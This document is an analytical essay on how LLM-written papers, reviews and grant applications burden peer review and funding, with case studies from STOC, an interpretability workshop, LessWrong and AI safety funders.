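In early November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely, or perhaps many more without new rules. The limit and the video didn't keep submissions at their old level, but they may have prevented a larger rise. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50% and 66%, and the same growth at STOC would have meant 1,200 to about 1,330 papers. That comparison seems to count against the rules, but those conferences had counted their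 submissions earlier in the year, and AI systems kept improving. At ICLR, submissions tripled to 60,000.

The count also predates the video deadline, so it includes any papers that STOC later treated as withdrawn. It doesn't show how many of the papers LLMs wrote, or whether the additional papers are weak. Because the authors' names are public, the committee could at least check how many papers come from newcomers to the conference and how many authors reached the five-paper limit.

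The reading load has grown. If each paper needs three readers, the 99 committee members would have about 50 papers each to read, up from 24, although outside reviewers take on part of the work. Watching every video once would add about seven hours per member.

### Judging people on a few works

University departments face a similar problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) points out that AI lets researchers produce more papers and makes it harder to tell what each author contributed. Recommendation letters help less than they used to because many now seem to be AI-generated.

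Fortnow quotes a statement by theory faculty recommending that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The statement also recommends testing more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk. With the limit, a candidate who used an LLM to produce 20 papers in a year would gain nothing from 17 of them, and the committee would have time to read the other three.

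Huiberts observes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that much of Europe already limits how many publications applicants are judged on. German and Dutch funders consider a few selected publications, and the ERC considers up to ten. A limit only works if people read the selected papers. When Fortnow was a department chair, he once asked candidates to upload a single paper, and he wasn't sure that his colleagues always read even that.

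The July 2026 cut-off also favours older candidates, who can still present everything they published before it. This matters little when two candidates finished their PhDs in the same year, but a committee in 2030 comparing a new graduate with someone five years older should probably apply the limit to both candidates' entire records.

### Falling back on reputation

The main danger is that reviewers who can't rely on the text will rely on the applicant's name and university. This can happen even if they have no prejudice and only want to find strong work. Suppose that half of the proposals from famous universities are strong, compared with 30% of those from elsewhere. Using the invented polish rates from the earlier example, the chance that a proposal is strong is:

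| | Writing is costly | Nearly everyone uses an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Famous university, polished | 73% | 51% |
| Famous university, unpolished | 22% | 33% |
| Other university, polished | 53% | 31% |
| Other university, unpolished | 11% | 18% |

When writing took a lot of effort, an outsider with a clear proposal ranked well above an insider with a muddled one. Once nearly everyone uses an LLM, every insider ranks above every outsider. If 80% of applicants are outsiders, they still write 240 of every 340 strong proposals, yet a reader who follows these odds would consider them last. LLMs would improve second-language authors' English, but by then better English would no longer help them.

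An organiser can reduce the problem by hiding names at the first reading and revealing them only when reviewers need to judge whether the applicants can do the work. STOC instead puts names on submissions, which makes authors accountable and helps the committee avoid conflicts of interest, but reviewers see the university before they read the first page. STOC could keep both benefits by showing the names only to the committee's chairs until reviewers had submitted a first score. The video would also have to wait until then, and a reviewer could still look up a public paper.

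Earlier funding also builds reputation. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose review scores fell just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because the unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterward. The study did not find that research achievements made possible by the first grant explained the difference. A panel that treats past grants as evidence of ability may therefore be rewarding a result that was mostly luck.

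In *Nature*, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon have proposed judging teams and their research programmes more than individual applications, with protected funding for people this might disadvantage. Trattner and LaRosa think this makes sense when applications are easy to optimise, but ask how a researcher would build a track record in the first place.

They argue more broadly that grant review often rewards readiness instead of good questions, as in their comparison of news research in a small language and in English. Researchers need time and money to get preliminary data, partners and a record of delivery, and panels are likely to give these more weight as prose becomes less informative.

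Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, judged by how much uncertainty they would resolve. A researcher might use one to find out whether a news organisation will share its data, or whether a new measure gives the same result twice. Even a negative answer would save the funder from paying for a larger project that couldn't work. A funder with £20 million could set aside 2% for 20 grants of £20,000 each. Because each grant is small, the funder could ask for one-page applications, remove those whose questions somebody has already answered, and draw lots among the rest.

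## Reviewing AI safety work with few reviewers

Interviews, small preparation grants and careful reading all need reviewers who know the subject. AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, has few such reviewers, while its submissions and funding are growing fast.

### Why a small field is exposed

A reviewer has to know a subject well to tell a well-founded claim from one that only sounds right, and parts of AI safety are so new that hardly anybody does. One example is corrigibility, roughly an AI's disposition to help people find and correct its flaws. Max Harms, sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that to a first approximation nobody understands it, Harms included. Many people think it means obeying commands or shutting down when told to, which Harms considers a misunderstanding.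 An LLM can write a fluent proposal based on either meaning, and few reviewers would notice the difference.

The people who would notice a weak submission also write papers, train newcomers and award grants. Ryan Kidd runs MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and reviewed applications for a $1 million grant round, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*. Lowe Lundin heads one fund and evaluates applications for a platform that several other funders use, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Each hour they spend on a weak submission is an hour away from work that few others can do. They are also likely to know the applicants. A chemistry editor who learns that a reviewer trained the author can ask somebody else, but in a specialty with 20 experts, all of them may have a connection to the author.

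The field also has few agreed methods. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, draws on machine learning, decision theory, philosophy and game theory. The founders of the planned Alignment journal point out that checks built for clinical trials or standard machine-learning benchmarks would not transfer well. For example, an editor can look up whether a clinical trial was registered, but has no similar check for an argument that a future AI would resist being switched off.

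### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. The field's main workshop has run three times, alongside large machine-learning conferences in 2024, 2025 and 2026. After the third, its programme chairs, Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, ran every submission and review through Pangram's detector. They used the same thresholds the NeurIPS chairs had used for position papers.

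Submissions rose from 143 to 320 to 801 in two years. The next table shows the reviewing load, assuming three reviews per paper and four per reviewer.

| Edition | Submissions | Reviews | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 143 | 429 | 107 |
| 2025 | 320 | 960 | 240 |
| 2026 | 801 | 2,403 | 601 |
| After two more doublings | About 3,200 | 9,600 | 2,400 |

A workshop can probably find 600 people willing to review, but not 600 who know the subject. If 150 of them do, they can write 600 reviews at four each, so about a quarter of the papers would have no expert reviewer even if no paper got more than one.

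The share of papers with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from roughly 13 papers to 190. This growth made up a little over a quarter of the total increase in papers. The share whose first author had submitted more than one paper rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Those six papers would need 18 reviews, and their first author would supply at most four. Single-author papers at TMLR rose even faster, increasing 13-fold in one year, which is part of why TMLR adopted its quota.

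Coding agents now let one person run experiments that used to take a team, so a solo paper isn't necessarily weak. But solo papers and papers by repeat first authors had more AI-generated text than the average submission.

The chairs specialise in interpretability, yet they often read an abstract three times without understanding its claims. Before review began, they ran automated screens for abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated and for invented references. A chair then read every flagged paper, and they desk-rejected 59 whose abstracts were incomprehensible or whose references included egregious fabrications. At three reviews per paper, this saved 177 reviews, about the work of 44 reviewers.

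The workshop's spotlight papers were mostly human-written, and over 90% of them had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated. The share of AI text rose steadily from the spotlights to the rejected papers, and heavily AI-generated papers were much less likely to be accepted. The high detector scores of the desk-rejected papers mean little, because a high score was one way to be considered for desk rejection. The pattern among reviewed papers is better evidence, and it matches what editors saw at *Organization Science*. But reviewers may have recognised the AI style and marked it down, and the detector can't measure how much AI the spotlight authors used for their code or experiments.

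When the chairs asked for permission to publish high-scoring abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused. Authors can have innocent reasons to refuse, but not wanting readers to see a text they submitted for publication is a poor sign.

### AI-written reviews at the workshop

In 2024, almost every review read as human-written. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and every passage in 17%. If the fully flagged reviews were spread at random, a paper with three reviews had about a 43% chance of getting at least one. Most reviews are only a few passages long, so one wrong flag can change a review's result considerably.

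Heavily AI-generated papers received an average score of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. The two kinds of review didn't always cover the same papers, so the chairs also looked at 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received at least one of each. On these, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher. If one of a paper's three reviews were AI-written, its average would rise by almost half a point, which could easily change the decision.

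With only 24 papers, the size of the gap is uncertain. If the difference between two reviews of the same paper typically varies by about 1.5 points, the true average gap could be between about 0.8 and 2.0 points. The comparison also can't show that AI reviewers favour AI writing. LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR were lenient towards weak papers in general, and the same could be true here, since all 24 papers came from a group that did badly overall. The chairs could check this by making the same comparison for human-written papers that reviewers rated equally low.

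The growth in submissions has other causes besides LLMs. Interpretability is young and popular, and the big AI conferences are also growing roughly exponentially. The chairs don't try to separate these effects. One workshop is also a small sample of AI safety. The researchers who submit to it know more about LLMs than most researchers and probably use them more, so the figures may not apply to other areas, for example AI governance.

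The chairs suggest naming all authors after double-blind review, even when their papers are rejected, as ICLR already does. This should make authors more careful. One reader objected that most authors in the current surge of submissions have no reputation to lose, which is probably true of people who submit once and leave. The chairs also raise the possibility of publishing detector scores and suspected false references. Publishing scores is riskier than naming authors, because a wrong or misleading score would stay next to an author's name for years. It would be fairer to publish false references that a person has confirmed.

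### The Alignment journal's plans

The Alignment journal plans to let authors and reviewers use LLMs freely while holding them responsible for the result. Its founders think restrictions would be hard to enforce, and they would rather change what the journal rewards. They would welcome a paper that its authors wrote with an LLM and checked thoroughly. The plans are tentative, and the founders expect to revise them as they see what works.

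The Alignment journal would first screen submissions with a system that looks for problems an editor can quickly confirm, such as an error in a derivation. At first, only the editor would see the results. If the system proves accurate, it could automatically return flagged papers to their authors with an explanation. The authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed whatever was valid. As the journal's founders acknowledge, this moves work from editors to authors, so the flagged problems have to be real and serious nearly every time. If the system wrongly flagged 30% of sound papers, the authors would have to answer a pointless objection to each one before anyone read it.

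Editors would also see the output of AI-text detectors, because the founders think obviously AI-generated text currently tends to be low quality. Editors would look more closely at submissions with high scores but would not reject them on that basis alone. The workshop results support using detectors this way.

Second, the founders plan to use LLMs to find reviewers. Large publishers rank candidates from databases of past reviewers and publications, but these databases work poorly for a young field that borrows from several others. An LLM could suggest, for example, an economist who has never published on AI but has worked on the same kind of incentive problem. An editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few seconds. The founders also plan to announce submissions publicly so that researchers can nominate themselves or others as reviewers. Both methods could bring in people from outside the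 usual group of reviewers, which matters more to a small field than faster reviewing.

The journal also intends to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible schedule is:

- $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of an accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers.

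A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one submitted two weeks early, with the reviewer abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable. At that rate, reviewing all 801 workshop submissions would have cost $2.4 million. AI safety funders could afford this, but paying everyone more wouldn't create more experts in the short run. Higher pay might persuade a mathematician or philosopher from outside the field to spend two days on a paper. However, government researchers and some foreign students may not be allowed to take the money.

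The reviewer abstract may be the more useful idea. A funder who can't judge a technical paper could read what a specialist thought of it, including caveats that an acceptance alone doesn't show. Reviewers would normally be named once a paper is accepted, which would give them a reason to write the abstract carefully.

Because the journal handles few papers, it can check the output of its own tools. Its founders are considering giving reviewers private AI feedback on their draft reviews, as ICLR 2025 did. An editor would read each comment before the reviewer sees it, which no conference with 20,000 papers could do. But the journal also gets too few submissions to run a reliable experiment. If it handles 60 papers a year and tries a new tool on half of them, it will detect only very large effects.

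### LLM text on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

A lot of AI safety research first appears on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for alignment researchers. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong. People who aren't members of the Alignment Forum usually have to post on LessWrong first and have a member promote their work, so LessWrong's moderators in effect decide which newcomers alignment researchers get to read.

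In 2025, LessWrong barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Established users could use an LLM if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the post. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice came close to banning LLM text. Moderators enforced the rule unevenly among established users.

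LessWrong's *Moderation Log* for June 2025 lists posts in which new users proposed grand frameworks for aligning AI. Moderators rejected some as LLM-generated and others as "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". In a small field, a moderator with a few minutes per newcomer can't establish that a framework is wrong, and may reject it as difficult to evaluate because checking would take too long.

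In March 2026, LessWrong replaced the style rule with a labelling rule. Text that an LLM wrote or substantially edited must go in a marked block that names the model. Lightly edited text, code, and text in the author's own words about ideas they developed with an LLM need no label. The site now automatically rejects posts by established users as well as new ones if their unlabelled text scores above a threshold on its detector, and it has lowered that threshold.

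The moderators reason that a post is a form of testimony. When an author writes that a result surprised them, readers learn something about the author's expectations, unless an LLM added the sentence. In that case, the author may also be unable to defend it when asked. This matters particularly in AI safety, where readers often rely on a researcher's judgement because the field has no settled method.

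Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He dictates a full draft, has an LLM turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. The moderators replied that this was fine and that their detector had scored all four posts he linked at zero. Nanda then asked why authors couldn't simply declare that they stood by every word. A moderator answered that people, including many respected users, judge this surprisingly badly.

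An established researcher can settle such a question in a comment thread, but a newcomer who works the same way may only see an automatic rejection. LessWrong's moderators offer to look at heavily edited posts before publication, and including that offer in the rejection notice would help newcomers.

Another critic argued that labels would discourage people from trying to automate alignment research, because they would have to produce a good result and then persuade readers to look at something marked as AI-written. The moderators replied that LLMs couldn't yet do useful alignment research without an expert, and pointed to the long list of bad posts they had rejected. That reply is quickly becoming outdated, as an OpenAI model has since found a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and mathematicians have checked and praised the result. One alternative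 to labels is a separate venue. *Mirror*, a new automated journal, publishes only interpretability research carried out and written entirely by LLMs, so readers know how the work was produced.

The Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety funders post, labels AI-written posts but doesn't automatically reject them. It first asked authors to disclose LLM text. According to EA Forum (2026), some people then disclosed uses that didn't need disclosure, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts that an LLM had clearly written. Since July 2026, the site has run the detector Pangram on each post and attached one of three labels, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written", or none. Authors can see the label while drafting and dispute it. A mistaken label harms an author less than a mistaken rejection would, but readers have to filter more posts themselves.

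### Money and the people who give it out

AI safety funders expect to give away about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The next table uses Manifund's estimates from November 2026, which are rough partly because some money passes through two funders and gets counted twice. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Takes general applications |
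|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | No, mostly calls on set topics |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $64 million | 10 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 2 | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | 1 | Yes |
| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | 1 | Yes |
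| All 13 funders in the bulletin | About $1.85 billion | 140 | Six of them |

That is about $13 million per staff member. SFF also uses 12 part-time evaluators and Lightcone Commons uses 15, so their staff numbers understate how many people read applications. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. Most of the money therefore goes to people whom a funder has found, already supports or has invited to apply on a set topic.

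Coefficient Giving says a shortage of grantmakers is the main limit on its spending. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in a 2026 recruitment post that a new grantmaker would probably handle more than $30 million in the first year, and that without one, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The organisation had extended the job application deadline because too few people had applied. It had also closed one of its open calls so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes much more time per dollar than answering grant applications.

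Readers of the post were sceptical. One, who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. SFF hires such grantmakers for a month or two, and they distribute millions of dollars based largely on common sense. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

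Muehlhauser answered that good organisations can have funding gaps because they want money from other sources, because other grantees could use the money better, or because they are waiting for staff to reassess them. He also said that SFF mostly responds to applications, while his new hires would mostly develop strategy and look for founders. He added that generalist roles often suited recent graduates. Another reader pointed out that the people he gave as examples had all attended Harvard or Oxford.

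Searching for a founder takes contacts and judgement that a temporary reader won't acquire in a month. But the waiting list that Muehlhauser describes contains known organisations with track records, and temporary staff could probably check whether one of them could use more money. The shortage may have eased since then. By autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a new call mentioned that a hiring round for its AI programmes had just ended.

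In the $1 million round that Kidd helped review, reviewers endorsed more small projects than the money could support, in a year when the field's large funders couldn't find enough people to spend theirs. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced the round and argued that the field lacks the capacity to spend its coming money well, especially on small opportunities. According to Manifund, the round drew 581 applications and funded 33. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. Funding them at the average award of about $30,000 would have cost another $1.8 million.

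### What funders do with LLM-written applications

There is little public evidence on how LLM-assisted writing affects the review of AI safety work. A few AI safety funders have described how they treat LLM-written applications, but none of those discussed here has published how many it receives or how they fare compared with other applications. EA Funds, for example, promises open applications and quick replies in its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund but doesn't mention LLMs.

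Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission. To manage the volume, it automatically filters out submissions "that our systems indicate were generated by AI", along with those unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. It doesn't name a detector or a threshold.

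If the filter works like the best detectors, it rarely removes pitches that people wrote unaided, but it may well remove those that an LLM translated or rewrote. A strong engineer in Seoul who used an LLM to translate a pitch could be filtered out and never learn why. Coefficient Giving wants exceptional founders and may give one of them millions of dollars, so missing even one would be a much greater loss than the time spent reading the filtered pitches. A person who spent three minutes on each pitch could look through 500 in 25 hours, or could at least check a random sample.

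The Corrigibility Research Fund gives much smaller grants and explains its reasoning in detail. Harms counts "LLM smell" as a strike against an application and gives six possible explanations for it:

- The applicant isn't fluent in English.
- The applicant is too busy doing research to write the application by hand.
- The applicant isn't very motivated.
- The applicant can't write better than the AI.
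- The applicant can't tell how bad the AI's text is.
- The applicant told an AI agent to go and find money.

Harms sees the first two as weak reasons for concern and the other four as red flags. The objection is only to obviously AI-written text, so an applicant who uses an LLM is not penalized if the result reads like an expert's work. Harms admits that this makes it harder to fund brilliant outsiders who lack the background to write a compelling application, and sees no way to avoid this.

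The fund received more than 100 applications by email, asking for about $2.5 million in total. Harms read them all and judged about 75% not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. Claude then assessed 93 of them separately, using a draft of Harms's criteria, and researched the applicants' backgrounds. The two gave the same rating in 73% of cases. Harms points out that rating every application "not promising" would have produced more agreement.

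Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an applicant was promising in about a fifth of cases, and Harms reread those applications. Harms came to agree with Claude in most of them, which meant dropping about eight applicants Harms had liked and reconsidering about four others. Claude had seen some of Harms's replies to applicants, so its judgments weren't fully independent, and nobody knows yet whether the changes were right. But the check took only about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, and Harms spent much of that time on other work.

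Claude also misjudged some evidence. When an applicant's code passed as many tests as the application claimed, Claude counted it in the applicant's favor, though Harms didn't consider that the relevant risk. In two cases, it took superficial references to Harms's work as real engagement. Applicants can easily produce such references by giving an LLM the funder's published essays, so a funder that explains what it wants also makes it easier for applicants to appear to meet its criteria.

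The Corrigibility Research Fund made eight awards totalling $132,000. The winners include an undergraduate, a palliative-care physician, the founder of a robotics company and an engineer in Tokyo. Harms describes many of the winners as not established in AI safety. The physician marked which parts of the application came from conversations with an LLM. Although the fund dislikes obvious LLM prose, Harms counted that openness in the application's favour.

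All eight, however, had either discussed their ideas with Harms or published work that Harms admired. Several first sent in weak proposals, got comments and came back with much better ones. Two had made contact months earlier after hearing Harms on a podcast. Outsiders did get money, but conversation helped them more than a polished first application did. This favours people confident enough to write to a funder before the deadline, and Harms has time for only a limited number of conversations.

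Manifund had more trouble with the same question in an essay contest. The rules allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it. Camerlinck, who had disclosed help from Claude, complained that the organisers removed his essay from the public list without explanation. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that they had hidden roughly half of the entries for low quality, which overlapped with LLM use but was not the same thing. The organisers were entitled to show only the essays they thought good, but if the rules had mentioned a quality filter, authors who disclosed AI use would have had less reason to think the disclosure had counted against them.

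### Known names or open doors

Harms writes that funders can often learn more from who an applicant is than from the application. If text becomes less informative, it makes sense for each funder to rely more on people it knows. Harms calls the result a streetlamp effect, in which known people get more money than they should and the field becomes insular. The effect could be worse in AI safety than in a large field because the same few people advise several funders. An applicant who makes a bad impression on one of them may have no other funder to turn to.

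However, LLM-written applications are probably not the main cause so far. Coefficient Giving closed an open call because it wanted staff to look for founders, and most of the large funders in the table don't take general applications. Large grants have long gone mainly through personal networks. LLM text is a greater threat to the small open funds, which are the usual way for people without connections to get funding.

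EA Funds argues for keeping such funds open because a funder that decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it is limited to ideas it has already had. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants for just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each, and many organisations got their first funding from it. Its successor started with about $1 million and one full-time grantmaker, so a flood of LLM-written applications could quickly overwhelm it.

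A small field's best defence is that it can still check submissions by hand. Spending five minutes on each of the 801 workshop submissions would take about 67 hours, or 22 for each of the three chairs. The same check on ICLR's 60,000 submissions would take 5,000 hours. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly assessed all of the more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, which came from 42 countries, on criteria such as feasibility and the team's ability. It then shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants to improve their plans, and funded 60. Even an applicant without contacts could have a proposal read and, if shortlisted, get help with it.

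Small organisations can also change their rules quickly. LessWrong rewrote its LLM policy within about a year, and the EA Forum dropped self-disclosure after seeing that people did it badly. The ERC would take far longer to make similar changes. But frequent rule changes are hardest on newcomers, who haven't followed the discussion and don't know whom to ask. Informal judgement can also be hard on outsiders. One critic, who showed a draft to the five largest institutional donors before publishing it, found that they applied no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. Without written criteria, a funder can't easily tell whether it rejected an outsider because of the project or because nobody knew the applicant.

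A funder can check whether it is increasingly favoring applicants it already knows. For each application, staff could record whether anyone involved in the decision knew the applicant beforehand, then compare the two groups' success rates every year. Known applicants may well do better because they are better informed, so a gap in a single year is weak evidence of favoritism. If the gap widened as LLM-written applications increased, the funder could reserve part of its budget for applicants it doesn't know and give the most promising of them a 15-minute call. Calling 20 of 100 applicants would take five hours.
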